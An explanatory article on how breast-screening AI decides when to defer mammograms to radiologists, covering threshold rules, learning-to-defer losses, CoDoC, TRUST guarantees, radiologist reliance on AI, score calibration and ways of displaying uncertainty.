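An AI that is allowed to clear mammograms alone needs a rule for when to leave the decision to a radiologist, which researchers call deferral. The simplest rule uses only the AI's score. The AI decides when the score is very high or very low, and a radiologist decides the rest. More elaborate methods also estimate how well radiologists do on each kind of mammogram, so the AI can decide the kinds they tend to get wrong. Most of these methods learn from readings that radiologists made without the AI, which is a problem if the AI changes how they read.

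### Two thresholds on one score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the simple rule on data from eight German screening sites. They trained an AI on mammograms from six sites and kept the other two for the final test, which included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

The researchers set the thresholds on a validation set held back from training. In their main setting, 97% of the cancers in that set scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the normal examinations scored below the upper one. The AI classified examinations as normal below the lower threshold and flagged them above the upper one. For scores in between, the researchers used a radiologist's original decision. They calculated the sensitivity and specificity of the AI and radiologist combined for a range of threshold pairs,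 chose the pair with the best trade-off, and applied it unchanged to the two new sites.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% (main setting) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

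The AI alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the main setting did better than a radiologist on both. This is possible because the AI was more reliable when its scores were very high or very low. Its AUC was 0.982 on the mammograms it decided and 0.951 on all mammograms.

The company Vara paid for the study and employed several of the researchers. Vara's later software, which German radiologists used in PRAIM, follows the same pattern with its "normal" tags and alerts.

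Two thresholds help only if extreme scores are right more often than middling ones, which isn't true of every measure of confidence. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) prompted eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, to report whether brain scans showed a tumour and to rate their confidence. On scans from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold selected a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less for any model. One model's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly identified a tumour and when it reported one that wasn't there.

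Results looked much better on scans from healthy volunteers. One model stayed within the 5% limit on these scans without deferring any, because it seldom reported tumours, but it missed more than half of the tumours present. A high negative predictive value can mislead a screening programme in the same way.

### The cheapest decision for one mammogram

Two mammograms with the same score can differ in how likely a radiologist is to judge them correctly, and learning to defer takes this into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines a combined loss that counts the model's loss when it decides and the expert's when it defers. In the basic version, every error counts equally, so the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

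Screening needs a higher cost for a missed cancer than for a false alarm, and it also has to pay for reading time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes such a payment by adding a fixed amount whenever the model consults the expert. For a mammogram with a probability *p* of cancer, the three options then have these expected costs:

AI passes it: *p* × *M*

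AI recalls the woman: (1 − *p*) × *F*

radiologist decides: *p* × (1 − *s*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*) × *F* + *R*

*M* is the cost of a missed cancer, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *R* the cost of a radiologist's reading. On mammograms similar to the one being assessed, the radiologist flags a share *s* of the women with cancer and clears a share *t* of those without. The AI should defer to the radiologist when deferring has a lower expected cost than either flagging or clearing the mammogram itself.

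Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed cancer 50 and a radiologist's reading 0.02. A doubtful mammogram has a 3% chance of cancer, and on similar mammograms radiologists find 70% of the cancers and pass 85% of the healthy women. The expected penalty is 0.03 × 50 = 1.50 if the AI passes the mammogram and 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 if it recalls the woman. If it defers to a radiologist, the expected penalty is about 0.62, made up of 0.45 for missed cancers, 0.15 for false alarms and 0.02 for the reading. This is the lowest of the three, so the AI should defer. The table compares this mammogram with three others.

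| Mammogram | *p* | *s* | *t* | AI passes | AI recalls | Radiologist decides | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 3% | 70% | 85% | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.62 | Radiologist |
| Doubtful, of a kind that radiologists often miss | 3% | 40% | 85% | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.07 | AI recalls |
| Clearly normal | 0.02% | 70% | 98% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | AI passes |
| Highly suspicious | 60% | 90% | 50% | 30.00 | 0.40 | 3.22 | AI recalls |

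The rule makes the same decisions as the two thresholds at the extremes. It differs for the two doubtful mammograms, which would have the same score but need different decisions. The weights are invented, and a programme would have to choose its own. With a missed cancer weighted 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary recall, the AI on its own would recall any woman with a cancer risk above about 2%.

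If all errors were treated as equally serious and the effort of reading were ignored, the AI would handle the first mammogram badly. Its answer of "no cancer" would be right 97% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the radiologist, whose errors would mostly be false alarms. The AI would therefore clear the woman without deferring to the radiologist. Because breast cancer is rare, a deferral method that only maximises accuracy will clear nearly everyone.

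### What the training loss rewards

In practice nobody knows *p*, *s* and *t* for a given mammogram. The model has to learn from past cases, each with an image, the true outcome and the expert's decision. Minimising the total cost directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss. For each image, the network produces a score for "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", and turns the three scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss for one image is

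loss = −log(share for the true answer) − *c* × log(share for "defer")

where *c* is 1 if the radiologist was right and 0 if not.

The part before *c* is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, which shrinks as the share for the true answer grows. The other part applies only when the radiologist was right, and it shrinks as the share for "defer" grows. When the radiologist was wrong, giving a share to "defer" doesn't reduce the loss, so training moves that share to the true answer.

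Over many similar images, the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the chance of cancer, the chance of no cancer and the radiologist's chance of being right. For the doubtful mammogram these are 0.03, 0.97 and 0.846, which give shares of 1.6%, 52.6% and 45.8%. "No cancer" has the largest share, so the model passes the woman, as the equal-cost rule does. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model flexible enough to minimise the loss perfectly would always follow the best possible rule.

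They also give a version for unequal costs, which weights each of the three options by how far its cost for that woman was below the highest of the three. At the costs above, if a woman had cancer and the radiologist found it, "recall" gets a weight of 50, "defer" 49.98 and "pass" 0. If the radiologist missed it, "recall" gets 50.02, "pass" 0.02 and "defer" 0. The network then learns to recall women with cancers like the one the radiologist missed, without deferring to a radiologist.

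### CoDoC: deferral on top of a finished model

A screening programme usually buys an AI that it cannot retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a small separate model that takes only the AI's score as input. CoDoC uses past cases with known scores, clinicians' decisions and true outcomes to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, for women with and without cancer. It defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they do better, and a setting determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.

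When there are few cancers to learn from, many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well, and most of them may do worse on new cases. CoDoC smooths the data to avoid this. Compared with a plain search for thresholds, like that of Leibig and colleagues, smoothing helped on a small American dataset but made almost no difference on a large British one.

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the AI's scores with the readers' original decisions.

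| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| The same, set for higher sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

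An AI that deferred some cases to the full double-reading process matched the sensitivity of double reading with a third of the readings and fewer false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues put the drop in false alarms at 25%, although it is about 20% when calculated from the rounded specificities. They also describe deferral to a single reader, at 0.15 readings per woman, as more accurate than double reading, which overstates the result because its sensitivity was three points lower. With single-reader deferral, the AI alone would have decided whether to recall about 85% of the women.

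The American test used another developer's AI on 7,074 examinations. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while requiring about half the readings. Only about 30 of the examinations showed cancer, so the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain.

Deferral does not always help, and CoDoC's developers found a way to check whether it can. They let the deferral model use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they tested it on, which set an upper limit on how well any deferral method based on the score could do. For the two best of five commercial programs that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, even this model barely improved on the program alone. A screening programme with past scores and readings could run the same check before buying a deferral system.

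Because CoDoC uses only the score, it would treat the two doubtful mammograms in the earlier table the same way. To separate them, a model has to take the images as input and learn which kinds of cancer radiologists miss.

### Training on the cancers that radiologists miss

Suppose a radiologist finds 45 of 60 cancers. One AI finds 50, including 10 of the 15 that the radiologist misses. Another finds only 43, but these include 13 of the 15. If a flag from either the radiologist or the AI is enough, the radiologist and the more sensitive AI together flag 55 cancers, while the radiologist and the less sensitive AI flag 58.

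Developers can push a model towards the second result. Mozannar and Sontag weight their loss so that cases the expert got right count for less, which makes the network concentrate on the others. In their example, the expert is always right about the larger of two patient groups, and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model trains alone, it fits neither group well. If it trains together with the deferral rule, it learns the smaller group well and leaves the larger one to the expert. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes other research that also aims to train models for the team's performance instead of their own accuracy.

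Mozannar and Sontag expect the gains to be largest when the model or the data are limited. A modern network can probably fit both the cancers radiologists find easily and the ones they miss, but examples of missed cancers are always scarce. The weighting can also make the model worse at detecting the easy cancers. It would then be a poor safeguard when a radiologist overlooks one, and unsuitable for reading alone.

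All of this depends on having the missed cancers in the training data with the right label. Many datasets leave them out, which makes radiologists look better than they are:

| Data | Which cancers count | Sensitivity of one reader |
|---|---|---|
| American dataset in the CoDoC study | Biopsy found cancer within 120 days | 96.7% |
| German dataset of Leibig and colleagues | Screening found the cancer | 87.2% |
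| British dataset in the CoDoC study | Diagnosis within 39 months | 62.7% |

Much of the spread must come from the definitions, although the countries and readers also differ. A deferral model trained on the American labels would learn that radiologists almost never miss a cancer, and would defer to them too often.

The harm is greater if developers take the label from the radiologists' own decision, so that a woman nobody recalled counts as healthy. If both readers missed her cancer, the training data record "no cancer" as the correct answer and count the radiologists as right. One part of the loss then trains the model to call such images normal, and the other trains it to defer to radiologists on them. In the London arbitration study, 371 of the 723 cancers were found only after the screening round. Labels based on the screening result would have marked all 371 women as healthy.

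Leibig and colleagues avoided this error by counting a woman as healthy only if a later screening examination was also normal. But they left out interval cancers, so their AI had no examples of cancers that both readers had missed. Radiologists also outlined the findings that had led to a biopsy for use in training, so tumours that nobody had noticed were not outlined.

Adding interval cancers and next-round cancers to the training data would fill the gap, but many of them were not visible on the earlier mammogram. If an image is labelled "cancer" but shows no tumour, the model can only learn general signs of risk, such as dense tissue. It would then flag high-risk women without marking the right spot, and the arbitrators in London had good reason to dismiss such flags. Developers would do better to have experts review the earlier images, as researchers do for interval cancers, and outline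 a tumour only where they can see one. Developers could use the remaining cases to train a separate risk model.

### TRUST: a guarantee for the dismissed women

Leibig and colleagues' lower threshold kept 97% of the validation cancers above it, but a programme that leaves mammograms unread will want to know how many cancers they could contain. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, calculate an upper limit for this and train the model with dismissal in mind. At the start of each pass through the training data, their method works out a provisional dismissal threshold on images set aside for the purpose. During training, it then adds a penalty for every cancer image that scores too close to the threshold or below it:

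penalty = max(0, threshold + 0.10 − score)

This moves cancers away from the dismissal zone, and the threshold moves with the scores as the model improves.

After training, the researchers used a fifth of the cases to choose the final threshold, so that at least 98% of the cancers there would go to a radiologist. They applied it to the other four fifths and counted the cancers among the dismissed women. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns that count into an upper limit on the cancer rate among these women. If researchers repeated this on new samples, the limit would be at or above the true rate in at least 99% of them.

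| Data | Cases tested | Cancers | Dismissed | Upper limit on cancers among the dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 4,797 | 119 | 19.7% | 0.70% |
| United States and Australia | 9,530 | 389 | 14.3% | 1.06% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, with a model trained on the other data | 4,797 | 119 | 13.0% | 1.06% |

With a looser target of 95%, the method dismissed 19.7% to 21.7%. The published limits imply that it dismissed one woman with cancer among about 950 in the first row and six among about 1,360 in the second.

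A limit of 0.70% is of little use to an ordinary screening programme. In the running example of such a programme, 0.6% of all women have cancer, so dismissing women at random would meet the limit. The limit is this high because the dismissed groups were small and cancer was much more common in the data (2.5% and 4.1% of cases) than in ordinary screening. The true rate among women dismissed in ordinary screening would probably be far lower, but the certificate does not cover that setting. To certify a limit of one cancer in 2,000, a programme would need at least 9,200 dismissed women with no cancers among them. PRAIM is large enough for a tighter limit. For the mammograms tagged as normal in its AI group, the same formula gives an upper limit of about one cancer in 4,700, though only for cancers that radiologists can find.

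The guarantee also assumes that each woman counts once and independently, which is why Shafie and colleagues certify whole examinations and not single images. It assumes too that the women a programme dismisses in future will resemble those in the test, and that the follow-up caught the cancers. Two features of the study weaken the guarantee further. For the first two rows, the researchers pooled results from five models, each trained on a different part of the data, so the certificate does not apply to any single model that a programme could install. They also report a result only if the model reached its target in the test data, which favours lucky outcomes.

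The training method looks promising. With a fixed threshold in the penalty, the model dismissed 15.5% of the Newfoundland cases and 9.9% of the others. Updating the threshold raised each figure by more than four percentage points. But the final Newfoundland threshold depended on only 30 cancers, so a few different scores could have moved it. On the American and Australian data, the version that dismissed the most women had the lowest AUC of the five tested, so a model can be better at the one task a programme needs it for even if it is slightly worse at ranking all mammograms.

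TRUST dismisses far fewer women than PRAIM's software would, probably because the underlying model is weak. The model's AUC was about 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the AI of Leibig and colleagues. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of dismissal on a larger scale, in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much. As in MASAI, the extra cancers must have come from how radiologists and the AI handled the mammograms that radiologists still read.

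### Radiologists who change once the AI arrives

To set the deferral rule, researchers need to know how accurately radiologists read the cases that the AI will defer. They estimate this from past readings, which is valid only if radiologists keep reading in the same way. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in expert behaviour. Dvijotham and colleagues assume that clinicians read independently of the AI. On average, CoDoC improved sensitivity by 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9 points for British readers whose decisions it had not been trained on, but those readers had never worked with it.

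Showing radiologists the AI's output can make deferring the wrong choice, as the doubtful mammogram illustrates. The AI deferred it because radiologists find 70% of such cancers. Reading unaided, the Nottingham readers found a similar share (71%) of the cancers their software had missed, but they found only 39% with its output on the screen. If the radiologist also found 39%, with the same number of false alarms, the expected loss from deferring would rise from 0.62 to 1.08. Recalling the woman without asking the radiologist would have an expected loss of 0.97. Hiding the AI's output from the radiologist should reduce the loss from deferring.

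Leibig and colleagues simulated radiologists who accept every warning about a high score, but PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. In the simulation, the lower threshold reduced sensitivity by at most about three points and the net gain was 2.6 points, so the warnings added at most about 5.6 points. If radiologists had rejected half of the correct warnings, the gain could have disappeared. They would probably reject correct warnings less often than false ones, and Leibig and colleagues point out that radiologists could also correct some of the AI's mistakes.

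Some recent methods allow the expert's accuracy to vary. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose accuracy and availability change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, focus on fatigue. They cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their model tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and takes on more cases when accuracy drops. In a test on chest X-rays, it raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.84 compared with a method that ignored time. The radiologist in that test was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

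In screening, such a model would get its feedback on missed cancers too late. Mou and colleagues found that their model hardly needed feedback when the expert tired on a regular schedule, because it could learn the schedule in training. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, and a radiologist's reaction to a new AI doesn't follow a schedule that the model could learn. Mou and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which accuracy depends on how many cases the expert has already handled. This is closer to the problem in screening, because an AI that defers more often tires the reader sooner.

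In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model how people react to the AI itself. They assume that people follow their own judgement when confident. When unsure, people follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which it agrees with them. An AI that often contradicts people when they are confident therefore has less influence when they are unsure.

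Suppose a person is wrong in 40% of the cases they are uncertain about. One AI is wrong in 10% of those cases but disagrees with the person in 40% of the cases they are confident about, so the person follows it in only 60% of the uncertain cases. Their final error rate on the uncertain cases is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. Another AI is wrong in 15% of the uncertain cases but disagrees in only 10% of the confident ones, so the person follows it 90% of the time. The final error rate falls to 17.5%, even though this AI is less accurate on the uncertain cases.

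Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people and one trained to correct them. On a non-medical image task built from people's recorded accuracy and confidence, this raised the team's accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. The design would be risky for breast screening because a radiologist who confidently passes a mammogram with a visible cancer needs to be contradicted, and an AI trained to agree would not flag the cancer. The first reader's trust also matters less when the AI is a second reader, because its flags go to arbitration anyway. The arbitrators' trust does matter, but it should come from the AI's record of correct flags.

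Radiologists can also give an AI's advice too little weight or too much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received an AI's predicted probabilities. They moved towards the AI's view but gave it too little weight, and on average their performance did not improve. The Nottingham readers, by contrast, seem to have relied on the software too much. A deferral model that assumed one of these reactions would fail with radiologists who showed the other.

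One remedy is to keep updating the model with readings from radiologists who work with the AI. Those readings would cover only the cases the AI defers, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring others to see how the radiologist does. This would reveal little about missed cancers among the mammograms an AI considers normal. If a programme sent a radiologist 2% of the mammograms that PRAIM's software tagged as normal, it would add about 114 readings for every 10,000 women screened. At the rate at which PRAIM's radiologists found cancers in this group, these extra readings would find about one cancer for every 675,000 women screened.

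## How the AI should express uncertainty

A deferral rule uses the AI's score without showing it to readers, but many programs also show the score to radiologists or arbitrators, sometimes with a percent sign. Reading a score of 87 as an 87% chance of cancer usually overestimates the risk many times over. Most scores only rank mammograms by suspicion, and developers often set the scale using images with a much higher proportion of cancers than in screening.

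### What a score of 87 means

If a score of 87 meant an 87% probability of cancer, about 87 of every 100 women with that score would have cancer. A score that isn't a probability can still be useful, as long as women with cancer tend to get higher scores than women without it. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* explains the ten-point scale of an early version of Transpara, on which each category should contain about a tenth of normal examinations. A score of 10 therefore places a mammogram in roughly the most suspicious tenth. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, 10,406 of 99,489 Norwegian examinations scored 10. Screening found cancer in 617 of them and another 87 preceded an interval cancer, which together make up 6.8% of the examinations that scored 10.

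Scales that run to 100 look more like probabilities but have the same problem. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* notes, for example, that Lunit's score is the score of the most suspicious region. Even if it were a true probability of cancer in that region, it would not be the woman's overall risk. If she had three regions, each with an independent 20% chance of being cancer, her risk would be 49%, not 20%.

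An AI is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated AI gives each of 1,000 women a 5% chance of cancer, about 50 of them will have it. Calibration alone doesn't make an AI useful, though. If 0.6% of women in a screening programme have cancer, an AI that gave every woman a 0.6% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify which women have it.

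### From the test set to the screening programme

An AI can be well calibrated on a test set and badly calibrated in a clinic, because the probability of cancer depends on how common cancer is. The conversion is easiest with odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the score occurs in women with cancer than in women without it. Suppose half the women in a test set have cancer, and the AI gives one of them a calibrated 90% probability of cancer. The odds are 1 to 1 before the score and 9 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In screening, where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the odds before the score are 6 to 994. Multiplying by 9 gives 54 to 994, a probability of about 5%.

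| Calibrated probability, half the women with cancer | Likelihood ratio | Probability at 6 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 87% | 6.7 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 86% |

Two Norwegian datasets show that the conversion works reasonably well on real mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used a sample of 13,896 examinations with extra cancers, 1,254 in all. Of the 2,155 examinations that scored 10, 1,002 (46%) were cancers, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 8.8. That ratio predicts cancer in 7.3% of the examinations that scored 10 in the ordinary cohort of 99,489, close to the 6.8% observed.

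The conversion assumes that the cancers and normal cases in the test set resemble those in screening. It fails if researchers fill the test set with unusually obvious tumours or healthy women whose images look suspicious.

A radiologist's opinion also changes the odds of cancer. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 45 of the 443 the radiologist flags have cancer, as do 15 of the 9,557 the radiologist passes. A score with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the first group's risk from 10% to 50%, but the second group's from 0.16% to only 1.4%. Both results are probably too high, because the same images tend to mislead radiologists and software. The gap still shows how much the meaning of a score depends on the radiologist's opinion.

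### The same score on another machine

Blum, Morant and colleagues ran iCAD's software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three models of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). Cancers found by screening had a median score of 75 on the Siemens model, 74 on the GE model and 28 on the Philips model. Three quarters of the cancers on the Siemens machines scored at least 56, so a typical score for a cancer on the Philips machines would have been unusually low on the Siemens ones. iCAD says the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

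With a single threshold of 23, the software flagged 23.5% of women screened on Siemens machines and 5.0% on Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines and 2 of the 62 on the Siemens machines. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips reduced the share of women flagged overall from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the software still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. Rescaling can make scores comparable between machines, but it cannot separate cancers from normal tissue if the software gave them similar scores.

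Ciurescu and colleagues describe an even larger shift in a British programme. At the vendor's threshold, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration lowered the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. If the AI had displayed a probability, it would have been as wrong after the upgrade as the threshold was.

### Hard images and unfamiliar images

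The Swiss results also show that an AI can be unreliable without appearing uncertain. More than a quarter of the Philips mammograms scored 1 or 2, which a reader would find strongly reassuring.

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic (Chegini and Mahloojifar, 2025, *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information*). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. For example, dense tissue may hide a tumour, or a faint shadow may fit cancer and normal tissue equally well. More training examples would not resolve this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance about implants or a new type of machine, and more training data can reduce it.

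What a programme should do next depends on why the AI is uncertain. A radiologist who regularly reads mammograms with implants may have no trouble with an image that is unfamiliar to the software. Sending that radiologist a very dense mammogram helps less, because the dense tissue obscures the radiologist's view too. In the Danish data, double reading found only 47.2% of cancers in the densest breasts. For these breasts, ultrasound or MRI may be more useful than another opinion on the same image.

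### Estimating uncertainty

One method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and compare their answers. If the answers differ, the training has not determined the answer for that image. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. It runs a single network many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. Chegini and Mahloojifar explain it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over every plausible setting of the network, weighted by how well each fits the training data.

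Both methods produce a set of probabilities for one image. A common summary is the entropy of their average *p*:

entropy = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the average is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. It does not show where the uncertainty comes from. To measure how much comes from disagreement between the networks, researchers can also calculate the entropy of each network's answer separately and subtract the average of those values from the entropy of the average answer.

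| Four networks' probabilities of cancer | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top row looks like a hard image and the middle row like an unfamiliar one. The bottom row could be a plainly normal mammogram, or a cancer imaged on a new machine that all four networks missed. Networks trained on the same images can miss the same cancers, just as two radiologists can, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. Simple checks on the file help because the software can warn, whatever the score, that the machine model was absent from its training data or that the woman has implants. In the London arbitration study, Google's AI could not process some such examinations at all, which at least avoided a misleading score.

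Another approach, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) describes a version for yes-or-no findings, in which the set can contain "present", "absent", both or neither. Developers take cases with known outcomes and record the probability the model assigned to each correct answer. They then choose a cut-off that would have kept the correct answer in the set for, say, 95% of those cases. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose probability is above the cut-off.

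The conformal method can help even when the model's probabilities are poor. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on retinal images, sets built from one model's raw probabilities contained the right answer at most 0.2% of the time, and the conformal method brought that rate close to its target. But the method's guarantee holds only on average across everyone, and it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. In breast screening, a set that always contained only "no cancer" would meet a 95% target while missing every cancer. Developers therefore need to set the cut-offs separately for women with and without cancer.

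Because the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 100%, those cut-offs are equivalent to two thresholds on one score. Very low scores give "no cancer", very high scores give "cancer", and scores in between give both answers or neither. Conformal prediction is a systematic way to choose the thresholds, but it does not detect unfamiliar images. A new machine also breaks the assumption behind the guarantee.

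### Uncertainty in 41,469 Dutch examinations

Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested several uncertainty measures on screening data from Utrecht. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI gave each of 41,469 examinations a probability of malignancy and a separate uncertainty estimate. In the simulation, the AI made the decision on examinations it classified as certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

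The AI classified its readings of 38% of examinations as certain. Its AUC was 0.96 for these examinations and 0.87 for the rest. This approach detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recall rates were also about the same. Among the women whose cancers were found at screening, the AI would have confidently passed only one. She had carcinoma in situ that appeared as calcifications, and the first radiologist had also passed her.

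HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) reports that the team tried eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region, and *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* adds that simple measures did at least as well as those needing more computing. However, entropy of an average mainly identifies middling probabilities, much like the two thresholds of Leibig and colleagues, and removing middling cases will nearly always raise the AUC of those that remain. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the study could hardly test whether the measure detects unfamiliar equipment.

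Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Based on the published cancer rates, about 59% of the cancers were in the uncertain group, so the AI left most women, including most of those with cancer, for radiologists to assess.

### Five ways to display it

| Display | What the reader learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A flag only | The score passed the threshold | Strong and borderline flags look alike |
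| A number | Where the score lies on the software's scale | Readers take it for a probability |
| A risk category | Which broad band the score falls in | The name suggests the wrong level of risk |
| A confidence for each region | Which finding raised the score | Readers dismiss a cancer that has a low number |
| A statement that the AI is unreliable on this case | Whether to use the AI's result at all | Readers recall the woman to be safe |

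Readers do not always take percentages literally. In the Nottingham example, the AI outlined three regions in a healthy woman, and the highest scores were 35%, according to AuntMinnie. A radiologist who believed that a finding had a 35% chance of being cancer would want a biopsy, since BI-RADS puts findings with a 10 to 50% chance in category 4b, a grade of "suspicious". Yet most of the readers who saw the scores marked nothing for recall, so they seem to have treated 35 as a low mark out of 100. This was the right result for the woman, but a display is poor if readers have to ignore its percent sign.

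Category names can also overstate risk. In the American study of women without earlier breast surgery, radiologists found cancer in about one in 96 women whom the AI rated as intermediate risk, a much lower rate than "intermediate" suggests. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the intermediate category produced 7,365 false positives in the Californian study, compared with 3,625 for the elevated category. The study's researchers warned that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt obliged to act on every intermediate result.

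Colours have the same weakness. One of the two programs that Martiniussen and colleagues studied draws squares whose colour changes from green through yellow and orange to red as the score rises. Yet nearly 90% of the mammograms in the top 5% of scores came from women without cancer. Heatmaps do not show how far to trust a score either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 14 studies had tested explanations on readers, and in one benchmark the strongest point on common heatmaps fell on the lesion in only 30 to 41% of cases.

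### A system that tells radiologists when to ignore it

At the RSNA conference in December 2026, Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented the most direct test of telling radiologists how reliable an AI's result is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the framework's three zones. The AI's positive result is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative result is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

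| | Mean sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Three-zone system | 95% | 94.6% |

Hall gives the highest sensitivity as 95% in the article and 93% in its summary, and does not give the number of readers or cases. Specificity, PPV and AUC did not differ significantly between the AI conditions and unaided reading. If sensitivity really rose by 33 points without a loss of specificity, AUC should have risen clearly, so the experiment was probably small. Bahl also calls for larger reader studies.

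The negative predictive values are far below the 99% or more that is normal in screening. If unaided specificity was at least 50%, a negative predictive value of 66.4% at a sensitivity of 61.7% means that cancers made up roughly 40 to 57% of the cases.

The uncertain zone can hardly explain the gain. Suppose readers found 61.7% of the cancers there, as they did unaided, and every cancer in the other two zones. They could reach 95% sensitivity overall only if the uncertain zone held no more than 13% of the cancers. Either the system placed nearly all the cancers in the other zones, or the "uncertain" label led readers to find or recall more of them. In the Dutch data, 59% of the cancers fell in the uncertain zone, and the same calculation gives a maximum sensitivity of 77%. The Dutch software and thresholds were different, but a three-zone system may improve sensitivity much less in a screening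 programme than in this experiment.

An "uncertain" label could also increase recalls. A needless recall is easier for a radiologist to defend than a cancer missed on a mammogram with that label, because the label is a warning of sorts. The extra recalls would seldom find cancer in screening, although they often do in a test set where about half the women have it. If 62% of examinations were uncertain, as in the Dutch study, and the label raised the recall rate among them by one percentage point, a programme would recall about 62 more women per 10,000 screened.

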